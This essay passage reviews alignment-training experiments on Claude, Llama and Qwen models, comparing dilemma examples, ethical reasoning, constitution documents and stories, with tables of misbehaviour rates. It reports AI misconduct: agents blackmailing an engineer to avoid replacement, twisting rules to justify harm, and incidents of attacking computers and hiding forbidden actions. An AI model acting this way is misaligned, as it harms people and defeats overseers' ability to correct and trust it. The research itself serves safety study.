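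The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had behaved well. For a second set, they told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote its responses, then removed that instruction before training. Both sets showed the right behaviour, but in the second the model was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. In a third set, the users faced the dilemmas instead of the model, and the model gave them thoughtful advice.

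| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows. But the instruction described a cautious, open character, and the responses may have taught that character as well as the arguments.

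The advice data raises the same question. Claude produced this data by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. Advice about dilemmas was therefore not enough by itself, and the content of the answers mattered a great deal. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better reasons and how much from better conclusions.

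The training sets differed most in how well their lessons carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but not those of separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in many kinds of situation. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had learned too narrow a lesson, and the tests could no longer detect this.

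The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. The stories describe the characters' reasons for acting, and they weren't about blackmail or the other test dilemmas. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning.

Variety helped here, as it did with edits. The models improved faster on the tests when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though none of the conversations required a tool.

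### The same examples with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated reasons from examples more cleanly. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

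The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on politics and culture. The cheese conversations were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. The conversations also contributed, because copies given only the documents showed the values less strongly.

This is good evidence that a reason can settle which of several lessons a model draws from ambiguous examples. But a mistaken explanation would presumably affect the model's behavior just as widely as a correct one. If the owner tells her robot that she avoids the vase because it is expensive, when she is really worried about broken glass near her children, the robot may keep well away from the television but move too fast near drinking glasses.

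The researchers then used the method against the kind of misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues studied. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being replaced can distort an agent's judgement. The training conversations were short exchanges with a user, while in the tests the model acted as a company's email agent.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
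|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the two combined. On Qwen3-32B, conversations that included reasoning eventually caught up when there were many more of them (up to 80,000), though the researchers ran that comparison only once for each amount of data. Reasons may therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs without always improving the final result.

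Li and colleagues also asked whether reasons do more than additional rules of the same length. They began with five rules, then either explained the values behind each one or split it into many narrower rules, with equal amounts of training. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Explanations had the clearest advantage over extra rules in stopping models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

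### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies compares all three remedies. Kaushik and colleagues compared edited examples with highlights but not with explanations, Guan and colleagues compared only ways of using highlights, and neither group studying explanations tested them against highlights or edited examples. The results also can't simply be ranked across studies, because a classifier that misjudges a kettle review has learned a very different wrong lesson from an agent that blackmails an engineer.

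The explanations in the 2026 experiments also involved much more text than a teacher's remark. Language models wrote millions of tokens of advice, documents and stories based on a constitution or similar text. An owner who tells her robot once why she dislikes it moving fast near the vase shouldn't expect the same effect.

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less optimistic than the May results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training data carries over much better than other data. Their experiments were mostly on older models and used a limited set of tests, which they warned couldn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.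 Lindsey describes the results of training more broadly, after real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

It is also becoming harder to check whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that a model's answers about what Claude believes differ from its answers when asked for its own view, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.
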